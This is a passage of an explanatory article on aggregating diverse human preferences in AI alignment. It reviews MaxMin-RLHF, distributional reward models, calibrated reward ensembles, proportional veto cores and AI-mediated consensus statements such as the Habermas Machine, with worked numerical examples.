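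They then tuned the language model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates for the first and second group in each pair. The second group is the minority when the groups differ in size.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
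| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, tuning on the single reward left every minority worse off than before. MaxMin-RLHF helped all six groups, and the first groups lost little or nothing. However, its reward models appear to have been trained on groups of equal size, so the first row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the second groups gained 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. Each win rate comes from only 50 prompts and has a standard error of about seven points.

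### What later work found

The claim about pooled rewards has held up better than the claim about the remedy. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 people in three equal groups, one preferring concise answers, one detailed and one technical. A single pooled reward model correctly predicted 56.2% of choices in the group it served best and 40.3% in the group it served worst. Separate reward models for three inferred groups predicted between 63.5% and 73.1%. The study was small and didn't tune a language model. It also didn't take a minimum over the groups, so the whole gain came from keeping their rewards separate.

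*SharedRep-RLHF* questions whether MaxMin-RLHF protects the groups that most need it. The paper repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to equal treatment only when the minority supplied at least about 20% of the data. A smaller group provides too few comparisons to train a good reward model, and the max-min objective can only protect preferences that the reward model has learned.

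Their own method learns features of good answers from everyone's data, then fits each group's preferences separately. They tested it on school mathematics, with a majority that wanted brief solutions and a minority that wanted step-by-step explanations in a Socratic style. It served the minority better than MaxMin-RLHF when the minority's share was 10% or less, but worse at 15% and 20%. At 15%, the minority's win rate was 24.9%, compared with 30.5% under MaxMin-RLHF, and at 20% it was 22.8%, compared with 31.7%. Sharing data may help a group that has very little of its own but hurt it once it has enough.

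*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves that when each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a group more than a certain share of its best possible welfare, however many people take part. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the links between methods like MaxMin-RLHF and voting theory are not yet settled practice.

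### Where the minimum goes

None of these experiments measured how varied the answers were, but a small example shows what to expect. A majority of 80% and a minority of 20% disagree about three answers to the same prompt. Answer X is worth 10 to the majority and 0 to the minority. Answer Y is worth 0 to the majority and 10 to the minority. Answer Z, a compromise, is worth 4 to each group.

| Rule | What the model answers | Average for the majority | Average for the minority |
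|---|---|---|---|
| Best average over the population | X every time | 10 | 0 |
| Score each answer by its worst-off group | Z every time | 4 | 4 |
| Choose the model whose worst-off group has the best average | X and Y, half the time each | 5 | 5 |

The second rule gives X and Y a score of 0, because each is worthless to one of the groups, so Z wins with 4. The third rule averages what each group receives before taking the minimum. An even mix of X and Y gives both groups an average of 5, which beats Z. The third rule therefore produces variety where the second produces a single bland answer, although both take a minimum over the same two groups.

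A KL penalty reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. If all three answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the second rule gives Z 96% of the time. The third gives X and Y 42% of the time each and Z 16% of the time. Entropy is 0.26 bits under the second rule and 1.47 bits under the third.

Economists call these ex-post and ex-ante fairness. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (2021), on dividing scarce supplies, points out that the average of the minimum can never exceed the minimum of the averages, and that a policy can do well on the second measure while every outcome is unfair. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) makes the same distinction for placing public facilities, and *Fair Prophets* (2026) calls the order of averaging and taking the minimum "not a cosmetic distinction". For language models, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) judges a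 single text by how well it serves the worst-served person, but judges a random choice among texts by each person's expected benefit.

MaxMin-RLHF uses the third rule, since the minimum in its objective is outside the average. In principle, it should not force a model into bland compromises. The model's answers to a given prompt could still be uniform, because the average covers prompts as well as answers. A model could always side with the majority on half of its prompts and always with the minority on the rest. Both groups would average 5, but no prompt would get varied answers. The KL penalty discourages this, because always giving one answer to a prompt takes a model further from a varied reference model than mixing two answers does.

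If Z were a good compromise, worth 6 to each group, both rules would choose it every time. The short, positive film review was a compromise of this kind. Max-min training therefore favours variety only when the best compromise is worth less to people than an even chance of getting their favourite.

In this example, variety also leaves half of all users with an answer that is worth nothing to them, whereas Z would have given everyone something. That matters much more to someone who acts on a single piece of advice than to someone who can ask for another poem.

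### Penalising answers that divide people

*Distributional Preference Learning* can account for disagreement without dividing people into groups. Its reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores, expressed either as a mean and standard deviation or as probabilities for a set of possible scores.

A developer can then rank answers by a low quantile of the distribution instead of the mean. For a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so this is a form of pessimistic aggregation.

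The researchers tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. In half of their training comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The reward models were trained without labels showing which half each comparison came from. For each jailbreak, the researchers checked whether a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. They also measured how often its scores matched people's judgments about which of two answers to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

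| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, ranked by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Set of possible scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Set of possible scores, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In one example, the prompt is a request for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer has a higher mean score because it is more helpful, but its scores also spread more widely because people judging harm would reject it. Ranking by a low quantile puts the refusal first. But caution alone is not enough. A standard reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons ranked the harmful answer higher just 3.7% of the time, but it matched people's helpfulness judgments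 only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

Scoring each answer by a low quantile is close to scoring it by its worst-off group. In the earlier example, the 1% quantile is 0 for X, 0 for Y and 4 for Z, so the rule picks Z, the compromise, every time. The quantile also determines how small a group can be and still affect the scores. With a 25% quantile, the 20% minority would have no effect, and the rule would pick X.

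### Harmless answers that people disagree about

The same penalty applies when the disagreement has nothing to do with safety. Suppose a witty answer has a mean score of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, while a plain one has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their 1% quantiles are about 1.3 and 2.8, so the plain answer ranks higher even though people like the witty one more on average. The small change in helpfulness accuracy in the jailbreak study doesn't rule this out, because that test didn't separate out questions of taste or measure the variety of answers.

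Much ordinary disagreement is of this harmless kind. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two collections of comparisons in which several people had judged each pair of answers. People disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers then recorded the causes of samples of these disagreements, often more than one for each.

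| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

One request in the sample was for a refried beans recipe in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and people disagreed about which response was better. A rule that penalises such disagreement would favour a recipe that nobody dislikes. It would also favour answers of medium length and conventional format, whether or not anyone likes them.

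Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models are not very good at identifying which answers divide people. They retrained the version of distributional preference learning that predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and it picked the preferred answer only 53.3% and 57.4% of the time, compared with about 65% to 68% for standard reward models trained on the same data. It scored 0.55 and 0.57 at identifying contested pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers' best methods scored 0.62 and 0.65. A penalty based on these predictions would miss many contested answers and lower the scores of some that nobody disputes.

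On a controversial question, the answer with the narrowest spread may be one that presents both sides. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that the tuned version of Llama 2 gave such answers much more often than the base model, which mostly argued yes or no, and that the tuned version's answers varied less between samples. This shows the kind of hedging that low quantiles might reinforce, but it isn't evidence about low quantiles themselves, because ordinary tuning produced the shift. A developer who wants the protection against jailbreaks could apply the penalty only where a bad answer might do harm.

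### Keeping several rewards instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) aim to reproduce people's disagreement. They train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first answer equals the share of people who prefer it. For example, if 70% of people prefer one answer, the reward models that prefer it should have 70% of the total weight.

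A single reward model can't reflect disagreement between people, because it must rank one answer above the other for everyone. If 70% of people prefer one answer, a model that ranks that answer higher predicts 100%, a squared error of 0.09. Two reward models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can reduce the error to zero. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of reward models is computationally hard, but that the number needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

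The method adds one reward model at a time, trains it to correct the errors that the earlier ones leave, and then recalculates all the weights. It requires data on how people divided on each pair, but not on who chose what. On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the division of opinion better than any single reward could, and the gains tapered off at around six. The reward models also ranked new answers differently from one another, most clearly on the three datasets that did not consist of summaries.

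A developer could tune one language model for each reward and pick one at random according to the rewards' weights. In the example with three answers, this would give X 80% of the time and Y 20% of the time, so the majority would average 8 and the minority 2. The minority does worse than under max-min training, but far better than under a single pooled reward. Developers could instead show users several answers together or let them choose a model. Halpern and colleagues tested the reward models by having them rank existing answers, so they have not shown how varied a set of tuned language models would be.

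They warn that matching public opinion may be the wrong aim on highly contested or sensitive issues, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. But they add that relying too much on refusals makes a system less useful, and that apparently neutral answers can have a hidden slant.

They also show how to remove reward models that disagree sharply with most people, with little loss of calibration. This could remove a real minority. If 5% of people want the opposite of what everyone else wants, dropping their reward model changes the prediction for each pair from 95% to 100%. That adds only 0.0025 to the average squared error, which could easily go unnoticed.

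### Whether a small group gets a veto

The main objection to a max-min objective is that it ignores the size of groups. Suppose that 99% of people value one answer at 10 and the other 1% value it at 3, while a second answer is worth 4 to everyone. Both max-min rules choose the second answer every time, so 99% of people lose six points and 1% gain one. The small group might also want something harmful, and *Distributional Preference Learning* warns that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

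"Veto" describes the rule that scores each answer separately better than it describes MaxMin-RLHF. In the example with X, Y and Z, the minority gives X the lowest possible score, but the max-min model still uses X half the time. The minority can limit how often an answer appears but can't block it, and the majority has the same power over Y. The *SharedRep-RLHF* experiments also show that a very small group may get less protection in practice than the objective is meant to provide.

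A more serious difficulty is deciding which group is worst off, because each group's scores have an arbitrary zero point, like those of any separately trained reward model. If we add 10 to all of the minority's scores in the example, X scores 10 for both groups, and both max-min rules choose X every time. A group can therefore gain or lose influence because of where training happened to set its zero point.

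The number of groups matters too. Only each group's average counts, so splitting a group in two gives its members two averages that could be the minimum instead of one. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that the worst-off individuals may belong to a group that is doing well on average, so taking the minimum over groups can miss them.

Voting theorists have studied less extreme ways to protect minorities. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) adapts the proportional veto core, under which x% of people can rule out roughly x% of the options. A group of 1% could then block a few answers it finds intolerable, but could not dictate the rest. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) adds a setting that gradually shifts the balance between majority power and minority protection. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives groups influence in proportion to their share of the population.

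Developers can also weaken the minimum itself. *Projection Optimization* (2025) treats max-min training as the extreme case of a family of rules with an adjustable parameter. Weighted power means are a simple family of this kind. They raise each group's average to a power, average the results according to the groups' sizes, and then undo the power. In the example with X, Y and Z, they lead to the following mixes:

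| Rule for combining the groups' averages | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric mean | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Minimum | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The geometric mean gives the same mix as choosing between calibrated rewards at random. The harmonic mean still favours the minority, but it removes most of the veto. For the 1% group, the answer that almost everyone prefers scores 9.8 under the harmonic mean, and the compromise scores 4. These milder rules still depend on where each group's zero point lies.

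## Writing statements that a divided group can accept

A max-min objective shapes one model that answers everybody. Other systems write a single statement for a particular group and try to win its members' support. Because these systems are built solely to produce agreement, their statements are a good place to look for writing that says little.

### Drafting statements and predicting agreement

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built such a system for small groups in the UK, who considered questions such as whether to lower speed limits. It works in four steps:

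1. Each member writes a short opinion.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads the opinions and drafts 16 statements.
3. A reward model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft, given that member's own opinion.
4. A social welfare function combines the predictions into one score per draft, and the group receives the draft with the highest score.

If uᵢ is the predicted agreement of member i, the score is the power mean

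W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

where α sets how much the system cares about inequality. With α = 0, W is the mean. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, and as α grows without limit it becomes the minimum, under which a single dissenter can sink a draft that everyone else likes.

When Bakker and colleagues asked the groups to rate statements picked with each of the three functions, none of the functions clearly raised the average rating or the rating of the least satisfied member. In the only comparison that chance could not easily explain, statements picked by the mean got a higher rating from the least satisfied member than statements picked by the minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that maximising the mean already helps dissenters, since it raised the lowest rating compared with every simpler system they tried. The minimum also depends on a single prediction,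 so one error can change which draft it picks. The experiment can't show whether a minimum makes statements blander, because the three functions produced such similar results.

Group members preferred the system's statements to those from the same language model with only a prompt in over 70% of comparisons. They also preferred the system's statements to their favorite opinion from another member 65% of the time. The second comparison was a fairly easy test, because people had written those opinions to express their own views, not to win agreement. When members started on different sides of a question, at least one of the system's statements won everyone's agreement 41% of the time.

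A statement could win a divided group's agreement by being so general that anybody would accept it. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the drafting. On a seven-point scale, those members agreed with the statements 0.47 points less than the included members did, but they rated the statements' quality about the same. Both groups would have agreed equally with a platitude, so the statements did reflect the opinions used to write them. But the gap is small, so much of the agreement may have come from content that most people would accept.

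One randomly chosen example shows a subtler loss. Of three people discussing speed limits, one wanted lower limits generally, one wanted them in some built-up areas, and one thought the limits were mainly fine. The system's statement mentions schools, fuel efficiency and pollution, so it would do well on a count of specifics. But it calls current limits appropriate and proposes stricter enforcement and more education, leaving out the lower limits that two of the three people wanted.

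### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this approach into the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. The machine replaces the social welfare function with a simulated election. A reward model predicts how each member would rank 16 drafts, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts in pairs, picks the winner. Shifting all of a person's scores up or down doesn't change their ranking, so using rankings avoids one problem with taking the minimum score across members.

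The members then rank several winning drafts themselves and write critiques of the group's favourite. The machine uses the critiques to write new drafts, and the members rank those too. Across all the experiments, 5,734 people in the UK took part, most in groups of about five.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator and earned a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In other experiments, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. The extra effort they had put into the revised statement does not fully explain this preference, because in a further test with 50 groups, members ranked revisions that used their critiques above new statements written without them.

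Discussion through the machine also left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured division by subtracting the share of members on one side from the share on the other, so an 80–20 split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to about one person joining the majority in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not converge. Statements by human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when groups preferred them to the machine's, which suggests that the mediation mattered more than who did it.

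Majorities grew more often than minorities, in 29% to 32% of discussions compared with 20% to 26%. But revision moved the statements toward minority opinions. Tessler and colleagues placed every opinion and statement on a numerical scale from disagreement to agreement, then calculated the mix of majority and minority opinions that would produce each statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques gave minorities more influence than their numbers alone would.

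However, a statement can move towards the minority on this line simply by becoming more neutral. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, a minority weight of 0.29 places the statement at 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 places it at 0.28. Adding the minority's arguments could cause this shift, but so could deleting a clear position, because a statement that takes no side is near zero, which corresponds to a minority weight of 0.5.

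### Evidence about vagueness

The most direct evidence comes from 155 outside raters who compared the machine's statements with the human mediators'. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. There was no significant difference in their ratings of how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

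These ratings count against the idea that seeking agreement always produces empty text, but they have limits. The machine's statements were 20% longer, which may have made them seem more informative. The human mediators were also trying to write something the group would accept, so their statements may have been vague too. A better test would compare the winning draft with a random draft from the same model. The comparison with human mediators also had no critique stage, so the ratings don't cover the revised statements, where a shift toward neutral wording would be most likely.

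Other work suggests that agreement does favour vague statements. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), about Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, reports that diverse groups usually agree more easily on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on specific ones. It warns that the resulting common ground may be too general to support a peace agreement, and calls for automated measures of concreteness to use alongside measures of agreement. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality separately from its support. Its scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality.

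A statement can also be precise and still not matter to anyone. In *Probably Approximately Consensus*, Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a debate about AI in which everyone accepts that most past progress came from universities. A less popular statement about whether companies should release their models openly may be more useful, because people disagree about that. Blair and colleagues therefore weight agreement by how often an issue comes up in the discussion.

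Larger groups make the problem worse. Suppose each person independently has a 90% chance of accepting a concrete proposal and a 99.9% chance of accepting a platitude. A group of five would unanimously accept the proposal 59% of the time and the platitude 99.5% of the time. For a group of 100, the chances are 0.003% and 90%. The Habermas Machine uses a vote and doesn't require unanimity, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay about the machine, concedes that maximising endorsement in large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". It proposes dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results in two further stages. This would give people a concrete statement from their own table, although the final statement would still have to suit all 1,000.

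Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, show that groups can reach equally strong agreement on very different content. Their participants repeatedly described an abstract shape to random partners and gradually settled on similar descriptions. Groups with 12.5% AI agents and groups with 75% reached about the same level of agreement. In the groups with 12.5% agents, 80% of descriptions compared the shape to something familiar, such as a rabbit. In the groups with 75%, only 5% did, and most listed triangles and squares. The agents were participants, not mediators, and the experiment did not use an agreement rule to choose descriptions. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' similar starting points and resistance to change.

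### Common ground and smoothed-over conflict

Some critics object to the goal itself. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's findings but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* cites the Habermas Machine as a system that optimises for consensus, and argues that democracy works by letting conflicts over values continue, so that people who lose a decision can challenge it later.

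Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that members may endorse it because the process was fair, even if they don't fully share its position. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* adds that common ground can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This only partly answers the critics, because members sometimes adopted the statement as their own view. In two thirds of discussions, members said afterwards that the final group statement expressed their current opinion better than what they had originally written.

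The reply does help separate common ground from vagueness. People can accept a vague statement because each person fills in the details differently. Common ground is what they would still accept once somebody filled in the details. Someone who wants to freeze the minimum wage and someone who wants to double it can both agree that wages should be fair. "We agree that the minimum wage should rise, but not on how fast" rules out the freeze and identifies the remaining dispute. The second statement might score worse on a measure of hedging, even though it contains more information.

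### What the proportional veto core guarantees

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue that the Schulze method is the wrong way to choose such statements because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. The minority's weight of 0.36 is an average across many discussions, so it does not protect anyone in a particular discussion. The paper recommends the proportional veto core instead.

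Under this rule, a group can block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

share of possible statements in S > 1 − group's share of voters + ε.

The core contains every statement that no group can block. With ε = 0, a group with 30% of voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of more than 70% of the alternatives to it. A group with 5% of voters needs more than 95%. Raising ε makes blocking harder. Chooi and colleagues call the smallest ε at which no group can block a statement its critical ε, which measures how far the statement falls short of common ground.

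The rule can remove platitudes as well as extreme statements. All the voters together can block a statement if they all prefer more than a fraction ε of statements to it. So if everyone would rather have a concrete compromise than a platitude, they can block the platitude even if such compromises are rare. But the system has to find one. Suppose that 1% of the statements a model might write are such compromises. Then 16 drafts have only a 15% chance of including at least one, compared with 63% for 100 drafts and 95% for 300. With too few drafts, a platitude may be the best statement available.

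Chooi and colleagues therefore define the core over everything a model could write, not just the statements in front of the voters. Their algorithm generates a large number of statements, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and deletes that voter's least favourite until one statement is left. The number of statements it needs grows roughly as 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the number of voters. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in their proof gives about 10,800 statements. Far fewer were enough in their simulations, where a similar rule was given only 20 of 100 statements and 20 of 100 voters. Its average critical ε on abortion was 0.0008, compared with 0.0108 for the Schulze method.

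They did not measure whether the winning statements were vague. Searching through more statements makes the winner less empty only if people prefer concrete statements when they see them. The result also depends on what the model tends to write. In the paper's example, a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Any group with more than 1% of voters can block the insult by preferring the neutral summaries. Likewise, if a model writes platitudes 99% of the time, just over 1% of voters could block a bold proposal by preferring the platitudes. If only half the drafts were platitudes, blocking the proposal would take more than half the voters. A model could therefore be a poor source of drafts if preference tuning has made its writing uniform. Chooi and colleagues suggest using a base model, or asking a model to write from the perspectives of randomly chosen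 voters.

### A statement for one group or one answer for everyone

A group that asks for a joint statement needs a single text, but its members keep their own opinions, and a different group can get a different statement. A general-purpose assistant that gave everyone the common-ground answer would remove variety from conversations where nobody had asked for agreement. It would also have to guess whose common ground to use.

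Chooi and colleagues ran simulations that show how that guess can fail. They asked a language model to write common-ground statements, sometimes with descriptions of the voters and sometimes with only the topic. They repeated the test with conservative voters. The table gives the average critical ε (lower is better) for statements on abortion.

| Source of the statement | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
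|---|---|---|
| Rule that picks from the veto core of a sample | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Language model that knows the voters | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Language model that knows only the topic | 0.010 | 0.278 |
| Random statement | 0.061 | 0.175 |

The model found reasonable common ground among mixed voters without knowing anything about them, but with conservative voters its statements did worse than random ones. A critical ε of 0.278 could mean, for example, that 80% of the voters all preferred the same 48% of the alternatives. Abortion was the most extreme of the six topics, and on healthcare the model did no worse with conservatives than with mixed voters. A language model simulated all the voters, so real people might react differently.

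Writing a separate statement for each group doesn't guarantee variety between groups. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, in which every group discussed the same nine questions. On five questions, opinions shifted in a similar direction across groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for instance, rose from 60% to 75%. Tessler and colleagues found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements caused the shifts, which may have come from the arguments themselves.

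A system can also return several statements instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a method that finds groups within a population and writes a statement for each. The prompt calls for "a single, clear stance" in a very detailed statement and rules out listing multiple viewpoints. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) instead extends the veto core to sets of statements. This suits cases where leaving out what some voters strongly oppose matters more than including what each voter likes best. A set chosen this way could still be bland, because one group's favourite statement may be the one another group most wants to block.
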